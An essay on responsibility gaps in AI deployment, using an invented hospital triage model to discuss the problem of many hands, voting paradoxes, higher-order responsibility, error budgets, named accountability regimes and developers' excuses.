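Errors can add up to an unacceptable total even when each party stays within its own limit. Suppose the hospital will accept at most 10 missed emergencies per 10,000 patients, and the data supplier, developer, integrator, hospital IT department and triage nurses may each add at most 3. If each adds exactly 3 and the errors affect different patients, the total is 15, which is 50% more than the hospital can accept.

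The safety manager's monthly count would probably reveal the excess soon. But if investigators then check only whether each party met its duty, they will clear all five.

No party could have solved the problem alone. If one had made no errors, the total would still have been 12. Two would have had to make no errors to bring it down to 9.

*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) uses a strict test of responsibility, under which someone is responsible for an outcome only if they could have prevented it no matter what everyone else did. None of the five could have prevented the excess alone, so under this test nobody is responsible for it.

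Having people act in turn can sometimes close such a gap. In one of Jiang and Naumov's examples, a dance team of one woman and two men needs a man and a woman in costumes of the same colour. If all three choose separately and the colours clash, none of them could have guaranteed a match. If the woman chooses last, she can always match one of the men, so she alone would be responsible for a clash.

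The same remedy fails in the hospital. After three parties have added 3 each, the total is 9. If the fourth adds nothing, the fifth can still take the total to 12. If the fourth adds 3, the total is already 12 before the fifth begins. So when every party adds its full 3, none of them can ever guarantee a safe total.

The example is a serious objection to a role-based theory that judges people only by the duties they were given. Lowering each limit to 2 would bring the total down to 10, but none of the five roles included doing so. If someone set the five limits and never added them up, that person is a good candidate for blame. If each limit came from a separate contract, there may be no such person.

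### A board that releases what most members reject

Voting can produce a similar result even when everyone meets together. For example, a three-person board's rule might be to release an updated triage model if a majority finds the data sound and a majority finds the tests adequate.

| Member | Is the data sound? | Are the tests adequate? | Is the model fit for release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
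| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Both points pass by two votes to one, so the board releases the model even though B and C both judge it unfit. If a patient dies because the tests were inadequate, B can say that she voted against the tests, and C can say that he never thought the model was fit for release.

A supported the release. The philosopher Philip Pettit used a more extreme case, known as the discursive dilemma, in which no member supports the decision. This could happen to the board if it added a third point, such as whether nurses have time to overrule a bad score. If A rejects only this point while B and C accept it, all three points pass by two to one. The board then releases the model, even though each member has rejected one point and so judges it unfit. Pettit concluded that none of the members could be held responsible.

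Braham and van Hees disagree in *Voids or Fragmentation*. B could have stopped the release by voting that the data was unsound, even though she believed it was sound. They consider such strategic voting a reasonable option, so she could have avoided contributing. On their view, a voter lacks responsibility only if some moral rule forbids such votes. Duijf and Van De Putte report in *The problem of no hands* that there is still no consensus on whether the discursive dilemma leaves nobody responsible.

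A rule against insincere votes seems right for a safety board. If B pretended that the data was bad, the developer might spend months replacing good data and leave the tests as they were. But B could instead have told her colleagues that most of them thought the model unfit, or asked for a final vote on the release itself. If the board's procedure allowed this and she kept quiet, she shares responsibility for the release. If it did not, part of the responsibility moves to whoever wrote the procedure. In a final vote, the board might reject a model after finding in its favour on every point, leaving the developer with no clear idea what to fix, but that is still better than releasing a model that everyone on the board considers unsafe.

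### Voids and fragmented responsibility

Braham and van Hees give a general account of how procedures distribute responsibility. In their terms, a responsibility void exists when several people's actions lead to an outcome, or to some feature of it, for which none of them is responsible. Responsibility is fragmented when different people are responsible for different features of one outcome.

They hold a person who is capable of responsibility responsible for a feature of an outcome on two conditions. First, the person's choice must have been a cause of the feature, meaning it was a necessary part of some set of actual choices that together guaranteed the feature. Second, the person must have had an alternative that, given the person's beliefs about the others, was less likely to make the person a cause.

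This test is easier to meet than Jiang and Naumov's, because reducing the chance of contributing is enough. In the hospital, any four contributions of 3 exceed the limit of 10, and each of the four is needed to exceed it. All five parties therefore caused the excess. If each could have reduced its own errors, all five are responsible on this test, while nobody is responsible on Jiang and Naumov's. Calling all five responsible gives each a reason to improve, but blaming them would be harsh if they kept to their limits and had no reason to suspect that the total was too high.

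Responsibility voids can still arise on the easier test. Suppose two friends agree to meet but forget to say where, and each has to guess between a station and a café. If they guess differently, neither is responsible for the failure to meet, because choosing the other place would have been no more likely to succeed. The same kind of mismatch could be more serious if a hospital and a developer couldn't communicate during an emergency and each had to guess which version of a model to return to.

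Fragmentation needs at least three possible outcomes. Suppose the hospital's board can release the model everywhere, release it on one ward, or keep the old procedure. Each of the three members votes for a different option, and the chair, who voted for one ward, breaks the tie. The decision has two important features: some patients now depend on the model, and most still do not. The member who wanted to release it everywhere shares responsibility with the chair for the model being in use, which matters if it misses an emergency on the ward. The member who wanted the old procedure shares responsibility with the chair for the model not being in use elsewhere, which matters if a patient dies on another ward from a problem the model would have caught. Braham and van Hees describe a hiring committee with the same structure.

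The main result is that if a procedure has at least three possible outcomes and no dictator, some combination of choices leaves a void in responsibility or fragments it. A dictator here is one person who can force any of the possible outcomes, whatever everyone else does.

The proof is easiest to follow with three options, *x*, *y* and *z*. If there are no voids and no fragmentation, anyone responsible for one feature of the outcome must be responsible for all its features. But someone who did the most they could for *y* is not responsible for the rejection of *y*. So if *x* wins, only people who backed *x* can be responsible. Braham and van Hees use this to show that if *x* wins when everyone outside a group backs something else, the group could have forced *x* whatever the others did.

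Suppose the smallest group that can force *x* has several members. One of them backs *y*, the rest back *x*, and everyone outside the group backs *z*. If *x* won, a smaller group could have forced it, which contradicts the assumption that this group is the smallest. If *z* won, the outsiders could force *z* while the group could force *x*, which is impossible. So *y* must win, and one person alone can force *y*. A further step shows that the same person can also force *x*, so the smallest group has only one member.

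The result is narrower than it may sound. It shows only that no procedure without a dictator can rule out both voids and fragmented responsibility, so a particular shared decision may involve neither. It requires at least three possible outcomes, so it doesn't apply to a board that can only release or reject. It also treats almost every feature of an outcome as relevant, including some that nobody cares about, although Braham and van Hees doubt that the voids would all concern trivial features. It assumes that whichever choice makes a person most likely to cause a result also makes them least likely to cause its opposite, and Braham and van Hees admit that it may be hard to establish exactly when this is true.

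Braham and van Hees would accept fragmentation to avoid voids. They reject dictators because one person can't make every decision in a society and concentrated power is dangerous. They reject voids because these would let culpable managers escape responsibility after corporate disasters such as the gas leak in Bhopal. Accepting fragmentation suits a role-based theory well, since the purpose of dividing work into roles is to give different people responsibility for different things.

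Fragmentation has drawbacks, though. People who want to avoid blame can argue that the feature of the outcome they are responsible for was unimportant. Fragmentation can also make people responsible for results they strongly opposed. On Braham and van Hees's account, people who voted for Ralph Nader in Florida in the 2000 US presidential election were partly responsible for George W. Bush's victory, because they could have voted for Al Gore. Similarly, a board member who holds out for a perfect model that no colleague will support could help a bad one get chosen.

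The account also assumes that the people involved know the facts relevant to their decision. Braham and van Hees recognise "epistemic voids", in which everyone has a false but justified belief about the situation. They had earlier argued that such voids are rare in committees, but find this argument unconvincing in other settings. The voids may be fairly common with learning systems. The hospital, the developer and the integrator could all reasonably but wrongly believe, based on a test report, that the model has stopped learning.

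### Is the responsibility gap just many hands?

Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that the responsibility gap around AI is an older problem under a new name. Llorca Albareda (2024), in *Uncovering the Gap*, an earlier summary of the argument, starts from the lack of control that is supposed to create the gap and considers three views of what an AI system is:

- If it is a moral agent that can bear responsibility, we should understand it as part of a responsible collective agent, much as some philosophers understand a company.
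- If it is a moral agent that can't bear responsibility, only the people around it can, and the difficulty is to divide responsibility among them.
- If it is not a moral agent at all, the same difficulty arises.

So the gap reduces either to collective agency or to the problem of many hands, which suggests that learning machines don't need an entirely new theory of responsibility. Much of what went wrong in the hospital could have happened with a paper form that several organisations had designed badly.

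The problem of unforeseen conduct does not reduce entirely to the problem of many hands. An inventor might collect her own data, build a robot from parts she understands, train it at home and use it herself. If the robot unexpectedly injures a neighbour, she is the only contributor, yet she can still plead, like Matthias's operators, that she neither knew nor controlled what it would do. Her duties to test the robot and limit its force may defeat that excuse, but the fact that she acted alone does not. Most real learning systems have both problems.

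Llorca Albareda accepts that AI creates new things to be responsible for, such as large databases and the criteria used in training, and that it affects more people because its systems are so numerous and widespread. Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, adds that there are "many things" as well as many hands. A faulty sensor may feed bad data to good software, so an investigator has to examine the connections between components as well as the people who made them. Software and data also have long histories. Someone may have collected the data for one purpose years before someone else used it for another.

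When a system learns in use, these histories are harder to reconstruct because people keep contributing without meaning to. Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in 2016, and it began posting racist and misogynistic comments after talking to users. Coeckelbergh discusses an analysis that mainly blames the designers, the developers and those who decided to release Tay, but he doubts that the users were much less responsible. Users who deliberately taught Tay to be abusive deserve blame, unlike the triage nurse, who influences the model without knowing it.

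Separate limits also cannot guarantee a limit on the total when the model keeps learning, because one fault can make another worse. Biased records might add 2 missed emergencies per 10,000 patients if nurses often overruled the model, and nurses who trusted the model too much might add 2 if its records were sound. Together, the two faults could add far more than 4, because each would strengthen the feedback that made the model drift. Even if the hospital lowered all five limits to 2, it would have to measure the total to be sure it stayed within 10.

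## Assigning what no single role covers

Somebody has to measure how many emergencies the hospital's triage model misses in total, and none of the five roles around the model includes that task. The hospital could make several people watch for the same danger, appoint someone to check that the roles together cover every duty, make one named person responsible for each duty, or take on the duty as an organisation. It can combine these answers, but each can fail in a different way, and some do not work across firms.

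### Overlapping duties

Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2025), in *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*, divide the life of a complex product into design, deployment and use. Within each stage, one main company usually answers for the others. An airline with a faulty engine can claim against the aircraft manufacturer without finding out who built the engine, and the manufacturer can then claim against its supplier. Between stages there may be no such company, and the manufacturer may blame misuse while the customer blames a defect. With a learning system, it can be unclear what would count as misuse or a defect, because nobody specified exactly what the system would do.

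Custers and colleagues reply that the stages overlap anyway, because people who use a learning system help to train it and its designers keep updating it while it is in use. Everyone with some control over an outcome should therefore share responsibility in proportion to that control. The proposal is most useful where it separates noticing a danger from removing it. An engineer who discovers an environmental risk in a production process may be unable to fix it, but still has to tell the people who can.

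The triage nurse can't correct drift, but she can report that patients with low scores keep turning out to be seriously ill. The integrator might notice that the scores have shifted, and the developer might notice that the updates have grown larger. Any of them could start an investigation without understanding the whole problem. Duties to report such signs are most valuable where one firm's work affects another's, as when one vendor's update disrupts another vendor's alarm and each thinks retesting is the other's job.

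When several people watch for drift, each may rely on the others. Suppose one person would notice it seven times in ten. Three equally attentive people who noticed independently would all miss it less than 3% of the time. But if each relaxed because two others were watching, and noticed only three times in ten, all three would miss it 34% of the time, slightly worse than the 30% for one attentive person. Attention has to fall a long way before overlap does harm, but three people may also miss drift together if they read the same misleading test report. The hospital should give each of them different evidence to check, and require a monthly report even when there is nothing to say, so that a missing report stands out.

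A company might also avoid learning about a system's risks so that it can later deny having had any control. Custers and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest mandatory training, awareness campaigns and clear policies. Training won't do much about a company that profits from its own ignorance. A better approach is to make checking for risks part of the company's duty. A vendor that never opened the monthly scores would then have broken its duty, whatever the scores were.

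Under their main legal proposal, which is stricter, everyone involved would be presumed responsible unless they could prove they had no control at all, though each would be liable only for a proportionate share. Ignorance would no longer be a safe defence, but even the nurse would have to argue about her share after every accident. Custers and colleagues saw the European Union's proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have eased the burden of proof for victims, as a step in this direction. AIhub reports that the EU has since withdrawn it.

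They would also hold the people who develop, deploy and use AI to fiduciary duties, the strict duties of loyalty and care that a lawyer owes a client. The comparison works less well for triage. A fiduciary has to avoid conflicts of duty, but the nurse has forty patients whose interests conflict, because moving one up the queue makes another wait.

### Responsibility for the design

Overlapping duties establish when people should raise the alarm, but not who must act on it or who must notice that everyone is monitoring the same thing and nobody is monitoring the combined effect. Filling these gaps requires a higher-order duty, which is a duty to see that other duties are properly assigned and can be carried out.

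Thompson arrived at a similar idea from disasters that his account of personal responsibility could not fully explain. The structure of the organisation often causes these disasters. Thompson argues that people who know about a structural defect, have the power to change it and do nothing can be responsible even for large-scale harm. But an investigator who looks for the designers of a bad structure soon runs into the problem of many hands again. The structure may have grown out of years of decisions and failures to decide. Some of the designers have left, some of those who knew about the defect had no power to fix it, and some of those with the power didn't know about it.

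Thompson therefore looks to the future and proposes that an organisation appoint overseers to monitor its structure and to change it or recommend changes. If the overseers fail, people will know whom to blame, even if many others contributed to the disaster. Thompson admits the irony of curing the problem of many hands by adding more hands. He insists on new offices because adding a line to existing job descriptions would not be enough.

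Overseers need both independence and knowledge. Without independence they could say they were forced to go along with a decision, and without knowledge they could say they were unaware of the problem. These needs can conflict, because much of what an overseer needs to know comes from years inside the organisation and from colleagues who have become friends. An outside auditor might never learn that a hospital's night staff have stopped questioning a model's scores. A ward manager would know, but may report to the executive who bought the model. A reasonable compromise is to appoint an insider and have someone with no stake in the purchase decide that person's pay and promotion.

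Investigations help overseers only if they separate faults in the structure from faults in the people. The commission that the US Congress set up after the attacks of September 11, 2001 deliberately avoided blaming individuals. One of its co-chairs later explained that a list of "bad actors" would have broken up the commission. In its report, the commission cited a "failure of imagination" and described information that nobody had shared, but did not say who should have shared it. Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism adviser, had less direct access to President George W. Bush than to President Bill Clinton. Thompson asks whether Clarke's superiors neglected their duty or the office was badly set up, which anyone redesigning the office would need to know.

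A report on the woman's death could make the same mistake by concluding that the hospital "failed to detect drift". The next overseer would need to know whether the safety manager ignored the count, never received it, or received it and had no power to act.

### Does the checking ever end?

If an overseer has to check that the roles are sufficient, someone may have to check the overseer, someone else may have to check that person, and so on. Jiang and Naumov (2025) prove in *Higher-Order Responsibility* that this regress ends under certain conditions.

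Jiang and Naumov keep the strict test from their other work. Under this test, when people act in turn, someone is responsible for a harm if they could have prevented it whatever those after them did. When nobody passes the test, a person is second-order responsible if they could have guaranteed that either the harm would not happen or somebody would be responsible for it. Third-order responsibility applies in the same way when nobody is second-order responsible, and so on. In Jiang and Naumov's example, a conference reviewer who doesn't review an assigned paper is responsible for the missing review. If nobody was assigned the paper, the chair of the programme committee is second-order responsible. If the chair was ill and had no replacement, nobody is second-order responsible either.

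In their main example, three factories, A, B and C, decide in that order whether to dump waste into a river. Each has 20 kilograms of waste, and 15 kilograms is enough to kill the fish.

- If only C dumps, C is responsible, because it could have saved the fish by holding back.
- If A holds back and B dumps, B could not have guaranteed that the fish would live, since C might have dumped anyway. But B could have left C as the one to answer for their death, so B is second-order responsible.
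- If A dumps, it is third-order responsible, whatever the others do.

If some combination of choices by the *n* parties would have prevented the harm, responsibility of order *n* or lower is always enough to find somebody responsible. If everyone except the last party follows that combination and the harm still happens, the last party could have prevented it and is responsible. If everyone except the last two follows it, the second-to-last party could have put the last party in a position to prevent the harm, so first- or second-order responsibility is enough. Each earlier party, back to the first, adds at most one order.

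Two orders of responsibility are enough to cover the hospital's excess. Suppose the five parties act in turn, each adding either 3 missed emergencies per 10,000 patients or none. If all five add 3, the total is 15, against a limit of 10, and nobody passes the strict test. If any one of the first four had added none, the total could have gone over 10 only if all the others added 3, and the fifth party could then have kept it at 9 by adding none. The first four are therefore second-order responsible. The fifth is not, because the total had already reached 12 before its turn.

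This shows that higher-order responsibility need not go on forever, but it is a poor guide to blame. If factory A dumps its waste and the other two do not, A alone kills the fish, yet this test makes it only third-order responsible. Braham and van Hees's less demanding test would count A as an ordinary cause of the death. In the hospital case, the result identifies four parties that each stayed within their limits and may not have known the running total.

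The proof also assumes that each party acts once and knows what the earlier ones chose, which is rarely true of a model that several firms keep updating. Jiang and Naumov cite a more general result by Shi that allows repeated actions, but its upper limit on the number of orders is much higher. For five parties with one yes-or-no choice each, the limit is 31 instead of 5. For twelve such choices in total, it is 4,095, although far fewer orders might be enough in practice.

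There is also no quick general way to check how many orders a particular arrangement needs. Checking whether *d* orders are enough means answering a question of the form "for every choice, is there a choice such that for every choice…", with 2*d* + 1 alternating parts. Jiang and Naumov prove that this is as hard as any question of that form, so the check gets harder with each additional order.

A hospital can stop the regress more simply by having a standing rule that a deputy takes over whenever the overseer is away, and having the board check once a year that both posts are filled. Each level then has less to do than the one below it. This won't help if the board is careless, which is a reason to let a regulator or the public see the results of its checks.

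### One owner for the total

The hospital can put a higher-order duty into practice by making one role responsible for a shared error budget, which is the whole limit of 10 missed emergencies per 10,000 patients. The budget's owner gives each of the five parties a share of 1.5 and keeps the remaining 2.5 in reserve. If the data supplier can't get below 2, the owner can give it another 0.5 from the reserve, which leaves 2.

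If the total number of missed emergencies now goes over 10, either a party has exceeded its share and must answer for that, or the shares were wrong and the owner must explain why. Under the old limits of 3 each, the total could go over 10 without any party exceeding its limit or anyone having to explain why the limits were wrong. The owner needs the count of missed emergencies and the power to change the shares and suspend the model.

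The count of misses takes time to show whether the reserve has been used up. In a hospital group that uses the model on 20,000 patients a month, the limit allows 20 misses a month, and full use of the five shares would produce 15. Chance typically moves a monthly count of 15 by about 4, which is nearly as much as the gap of 5 between the two figures. Over three months the gap grows to 15, between 45 misses and 60, while the typical chance variation grows only to about 7, so the owner can begin to tell them apart.

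The budget works if errors add up, but they may not. *Ethical issues in multi-agent AI systems for healthcare*, a review of 21 publications, concludes that systems of several interacting AI agents do more than "add" risks to those of existing medical AI, partly because errors spread from one component to another. The same problem can arise between a single model and a nurse. In this invented example, the model scores some emergencies too low, and the nurses catch most of them. Figures are per 10,000 patients.

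| Situation | Emergencies scored too low | Proportion the nurses fail to catch | Missed emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both normal | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| Model worse | 25 | 10% | 2.5 |
| Nurses less watchful | 10 | 25% | 2.5 |
| Both worse | 25 | 25% | 6.25 |

Each fault alone adds 1.5, exactly one share, but together they add 5.25. If the other three parties also use their full shares, the total is 10.75. This exceeds the hospital's limit even with the reserve, although each of the five parties would be within its share if tested separately. It is also unclear which party should be held responsible for the extra 2.25, since it would not have occurred without both faults.

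An owner who knows that the two faults multiply can set different limits. If the model may score at most 15 emergencies too low and the nurses may miss at most 15% of those, the two together can cause at most 2.25 misses. But the owner has to discover the connection first, for instance by testing a new version of the model with tired nurses at the end of a shift as well as on old records.

Drift is harder to handle, because the model trains on its own mistakes and the connection strengthens over time. No fixed reserve can absorb an error that keeps growing. The owner must be able to stop the learning as soon as the total error rises, before anyone has explained why. The budget is still worth having, because without it nobody would be responsible for looking for the connection.

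### A name beside each duty

Another answer to the problem of many hands is to make one named person responsible for each duty, since an owner is little use if the post is vacant or held by a committee whose members can blame one another. *Governing Generative AI in Healthcare* proposes a similar measure for hospitals, which would assign an owner to each of six tasks before using a system that generates text. The tasks include validating the model, checking its outputs, detecting harm and keeping the records needed for an audit.

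British banking has tried this on a large scale. After the 2008 financial crisis and the LIBOR scandal, in which bank staff manipulated an important interest rate, a parliamentary commission reported in 2013 that senior bankers had avoided blame by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. The Senior Managers regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016, tries to remove both excuses. Every senior manager has a written statement of their responsibilities. The bank also keeps a responsibilities map, which shows who manages each area and who reports to whom, so that regulators can look for areas nobody is responsible for.

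The original legislation would have presumed a manager responsible for a breach in their area unless the manager proved otherwise, much as Custers and colleagues propose for AI. Parliament replaced that rule in 2016, and the regulator must now show that the manager failed to take reasonable steps.

Public penalties have been rare. In 2018 regulators fined Jes Staley, then the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower. Another case is closer to the problems of a supply chain. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system run by Sabis, a company in the same group, and many customers lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that the bank supervised Sabis adequately. He had relied too readily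 on Sabis's assurances that it was ready. A named person can therefore remain responsible for supervising work that another company does.

So few penalties could mean either that managers have become more careful or that failures are hard to prove. The regime's best feature may be that it names senior people. A senior manager can usually get the information and stop the project, whereas a junior employee made responsible for catching drift would be blamed for failures they had little power to prevent.

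The UK has no separate senior manager role for AI. In September 2025 the Financial Conduct Authority said it planned no extra rules for AI and would rely on existing ones, including this regime. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee called for guidance by the end of 2026 on how much assurance senior managers should have about the AI their firms use. The request was sensible, because "reasonable steps" means little to a manager who doesn't know how much testing of a learning system is enough.

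Naming a person for each limit would not have been enough to solve the hospital's problem. Five people could each have signed for a limit of 3, and the total would still have been 15. A responsibility map helps with this only if it includes an entry for the total.

### The organisation as role-holder

People named as responsible also leave their jobs, and sometimes no one person's fault is serious enough to blame them for. Five departments might each be slightly careless and together make the emergency department unsafe. The hospital itself can then be at fault, if it had a duty to run a safe triage system.

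Philosophers disagree about whether an organisation can be a moral agent, but Thompson points out that people can fine or condemn one without settling that question, and the organisation is often best placed to pay compensation and carry out reforms. A hospital can hold a duty in at least this sense because it has a procedure for making decisions, it can change its practices when it receives a complaint, and its obligations remain when its staff change.

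When a task such as reading a report is assigned to a hospital, someone who works there has to do it, so the list of roles also needs to name a post at the hospital for each task.

Some proposals go further and would treat an AI system's makers, sellers and users as a single role-holder, bundling their responsibilities and paying for any damage from a common fund. The objection is that these people don't form a group that can act. They share no activity, don't see themselves as a body, and are connected only by some involvement with the same machine. In the triage case, a fund could still compensate the woman's family, but it would not give its contributors any way to decide together to stop the model learning.

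The formal work on group responsibility has a similar difficulty. A common approach is to hold responsible the smallest group that could have prevented the harm by acting together. In the hospital, any two of the five parties could have kept the total at 9 by adding nothing. There are ten such pairs, and together they include everyone. Jiang and Naumov warn that this kind of responsibility can lead to a "circle of blame". Some of these pairs, such as the data supplier and the nurses, have also never been in contact.

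The objection holds for the parties as they are now, but they could become a group. If the hospital, the developer and the integrator set up a joint safety board that met regularly, received the count of missed emergencies and could suspend the model, the board would have a shared task and a way of making decisions, so people could fairly criticise it if it did nothing. The data supplier, which sold its records once and had no further involvement, would probably not be part of the group.

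### Inside one firm and across a supply chain

Inside one firm, making an overseer responsible for the total is the strongest of the four answers. The firm can order its departments to hand over data, change their limits and stop a system on the same day. Named managers make it clear who must act, and the firm keeps the duty when they leave. Overlapping duties are a useful backup, though colleagues who share an office are especially likely to assume that someone else has reported a problem.

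No one can give all those orders across a supply chain. Supervision failed between TSB and Sabis even though they belonged to the same group, and a hospital has much less influence over a developer with hundreds of other customers. Duties to report are the easiest to extend from one firm to another, because a contract can require a warning without either side giving up control of its own work.

The hospital is best placed to take responsibility for the total because it can see what happens to its patients and can stop using the model without its suppliers' agreement. Its contracts must give it advance notice of updates and the right to return to an earlier version. If the developer refuses to say how many errors its model adds, the hospital can't rely on a share of 1.5. It has to measure the added errors itself on a trial ward or buy a different model.

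Some faults are too small for any one hospital to find. Suppose an update adds one missed emergency per 10,000 patients. A hospital that sees 2,000 emergency patients a month would have one extra miss every five months and could not distinguish it from chance. Two hundred such hospitals would normally expect 400 misses a month in total, and the update would add 40, which is about twice the usual variation. The developer is the only one of the five parties that deals with all two hundred hospitals, so it should be responsible for collecting their counts of missed emergencies, and a regulator should be able to inspect them.

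## Who sets the roles, and when a role becomes an excuse

The hospital and its suppliers could give every duty an owner and still do wrong. The owners might think they need to care only about their own duties, and the people who assigned the duties might have kept the easy ones for themselves and given the risky ones to people who couldn't refuse.

### The man who scheduled the trains

In *Social Structures and their Threats to Moral Agency*, MacIntyre (1999) imagines a railway official called J. Early in his career, J was mildly curious about what his trains carried, but his superiors told him to attend only to his own role, and he got into the habit of not knowing. Later the trains carried munitions and took Jews to extermination camps. When questioned afterwards, J said sincerely that it was not for someone in his position to know, and that he had done his duty.

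MacIntyre accepts that a role can properly limit what its holder considers. An examiner should give the prize to the candidate with the highest marks, even if that candidate is arrogant and winning will make him worse. But a clerk in a lost property office can't justify handing a gun back to an owner he knows to be dangerously paranoid by saying that returning property is his job. MacIntyre thinks moral agents must be able to tell such cases apart, though he gives no rule for doing so.

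It helps to ask whom the ignorance protects. The examiner's ignorance protects the other candidates from favouritism, while J's protected the people who ran the railway from awkward questions. In the hospital, the triage nurse should ignore how rich or polite a patient is. An engineer at the developer who deliberately avoids learning what happens to patients with low scores is more like J.

Everyone around J believed that the standards of his role were the best there were, so blaming him means blaming him for failing to question what nobody else questioned. MacIntyre thinks people need three things before they can question such standards. They must see themselves as more than the roles they hold. They need grounds for trusting their own judgement, which they get by testing it in argument with colleagues, family and friends. They must also see themselves as accountable to others for the kind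 of person they are, as well as for how they do their job. All three require places where people can question how things are done.

Such places can disappear. In the 1970s MacIntyre took part in a study of American power companies, whose executives gave somewhat different answers to much the same questions depending on whether they spoke as executives, parents or citizens, and seemed unaware of it. They could consider a cut in total electricity use as citizens but not as executives. MacIntyre calls this compartmentalization. Each part of life has its own norms about what is relevant, and people respond with a joke or silence when someone raises a concern from another part.

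MacIntyre argues that people who live like this helped to create their own apparent excuse. Even a ticket seller has to decide whether to work carefully or carelessly, and sooner or later such decisions raise the question of whether to go on doing the job that way. The person has to cooperate in not thinking any further. J is even more clearly responsible, because he knew the limits of his role and was proud to stay within them.

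The argument fits J better than it fits a newly hired engineer, because J was curious and learned not to be. Someone who joins a team where nobody ever mentions patients has no curiosity to suppress yet. It would be harsh to hold her partly responsible for her own ignorance in her first month, but fairer after five years.

Defenders of a role-based theory can reply that every role should include a duty to notice and report harm, much like Gotterbarn's positive responsibility. That works when the people who write the roles mean well. J's superiors would never have written such a duty into his role, so defenders can condemn him only by appealing to ordinary duties of care that don't come from any role.

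### How engineers pass responsibility along

J is an invented and extreme case, but people who build AI systems have given milder versions of his defence in interviews. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 AI engineers from companies, universities and open-source projects on four continents. The engineers readily acknowledged that AI could do harm, but they nearly always thought that someone outside their own team should deal with it.

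Their accounts depended on where they worked in the chain. One person far from any user compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment whose customer uses it to make gun barrels. An engineer in the middle had built translation demonstrations from existing components. He said he was not fully responsible for the underlying software, assumed that the next engineer would know about bias, and placed final responsibility on the client. The technical lead at a company that made virtual reality services for defence clients worked close to the users, and was relieved that programme managers kept him away from customers.

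Widder and Nafus connect this to modularity, the practice of dividing software into parts so that people can work on one without knowing the details of the others. Modularity makes large programs manageable, but it also gets engineers used to treating everything outside their part as somebody else's concern, including the people the software might hurt.

In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), some product managers likewise said they had done nothing about responsible AI because they believed other teams were handling it. Most of them worked in larger, more specialised organisations. One said he trusted that colleagues had already approved the tool. When several people watching for the same danger rely on each other in this way, they can all miss it.

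Some of the ignorance is real, however. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of five years of research, describes developers of general models who can't see data from the models' eventual users, and developers of applications who know little about the design of the models they build on. Neither group could fix this just by being more conscientious, because they need access to the missing information and someone has to write that access into a contract.

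### What developers say in their own defence

*Excuses, excuses* (Griffin, Green and Welie, 2025) compares what developers have told researchers with MacIntyre's account of moral agency and with Thompson's and Nissenbaum's work on the problem of many hands. According to Devdiscourse's *'Problem of many hands' shields AI developers from blame*, the paper draws on 12 empirical studies and answers four excuses.

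| Excuse | What developers say | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | They are responsible only for the uses they intended | Someone who foresees misuse should at least design against it |
| Ignorance | Nobody can predict how others will use a system | Developers select and organise the data, so they are best placed to anticipate misuse |
| Compulsion | The organisation told them to do it | They still choose many of the settings and thresholds |
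| Inevitability | Harms such as bias come with progress | People who expect a harm should prepare for it |

The reply to the excuse of compulsion works in the hospital case. An engineer at the developer may have had no say in whether to sell the triage model, but could have chosen a more cautious setting or argued for one. The reply to the excuse of ignorance goes too far, because a developer who never sees patient outcomes will struggle to anticipate some failures that the hospital could more easily foresee. But the developer can't plead ignorance that a single question to the hospital would have resolved.

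Griffin, Green and Welie find that developers see themselves as responsible for more than their role, but have no strong community to scrutinise the ethics of their choices, and often work in places that make it hard to act on their conscience. So developers tend to meet the first of MacIntyre's conditions but lack the social support that the other two require. However, Devdiscourse reports that some developers admitted they had never seriously considered the effects of their code on society, and that those in mature organisations with established quality systems were more likely to ask colleagues for advice.

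Without support, people resist in private. One of Widder and Nafus's interviewees was asked to help a client track garment workers by video. She watched the footage, saw people working from six in the morning until nine at night, and realised that the system would count their rests as doing nothing. Her team kept giving the project low priority until the client went away. Griffin, who has interviewed more than 40 developers, describes similar tactics in Maastricht University's *AI's moral architects*. Developers can resign, do the job badly on purpose, or pretend that an unethical request is technically impossible. They can also become whistleblowers, but that often ends their careers. The delay may have spared the garment workers, but the client could hire another team and would never learn why the first one objected.

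People who agree to talk about ethics for an hour are probably more thoughtful about it than their colleagues, so these studies may overstate how many developers look beyond their role. Developers can also use a lack of support as an excuse. But other work describes the same obstacles. *The ethical wisdom of AI developers* (Griffin, 2024) lists the narrow scope of technical work, the lack of time for reflection and incentives that reward profit and prestige. *Responsible AI Practices* (Ruster) includes the power to act and organisational culture among four common barriers. The developer of the triage model could therefore let its engineers visit an emergency department, show them what happened to patients with low scores, and name a colleague outside the project to whom they could take doubts, since telling them to care more would achieve little.

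### When the powerful write the roles

The second objection would remain even if everyone were conscientious. Executives and lawyers usually write the roles, and their list can cover every task and still be unjust. It can create a moral crumple zone, where the nurse takes the blame for a system she hardly controls. A role can also be unfair when nothing goes wrong. Widder and Nafus found that teams often left ethics work undone when it didn't fit neatly into a task, or passed it to contractors and other low-status staff. One woman felt pigeonholed into doing the pre-release administrative steps that nobody else wanted to do.

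Suppose the hospital asks the nurse to rank one patient in ten before she sees the model's score. If she sees 80 patients in a shift and each ranking takes five minutes, that adds 40 minutes of work. Unless the hospital removes other tasks, the time will come out of her breaks or the care of other patients. The duty would belong to someone able to perform it, and the safety manager would get useful data, but the nurse or her other patients would lose that time without having had a say.

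Consent is one condition for a role to bind its holder fairly. The nurse agreed to be a nurse, perhaps before anyone had thought of using a model. That agreement covers reasonable changes in how nurses work, but it is hard to argue that it covers checking a supplier's software. A new duty that exposes her to a new kind of blame should require her to agree again.

If the model saves the hospital money but adds to the nurse's work and legal risk, she should get some of the benefit in pay, time or protection against claims. But a bonus can't make up for giving her a duty she has no means of performing, because the hospital would only be paying her to take the blame.

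The last condition is that the person has a real chance to refuse the duty and keep the job. Downie's remark that a person can always resign is much less true of a nurse with a mortgage in a town with one hospital than of an engineer with three job offers.

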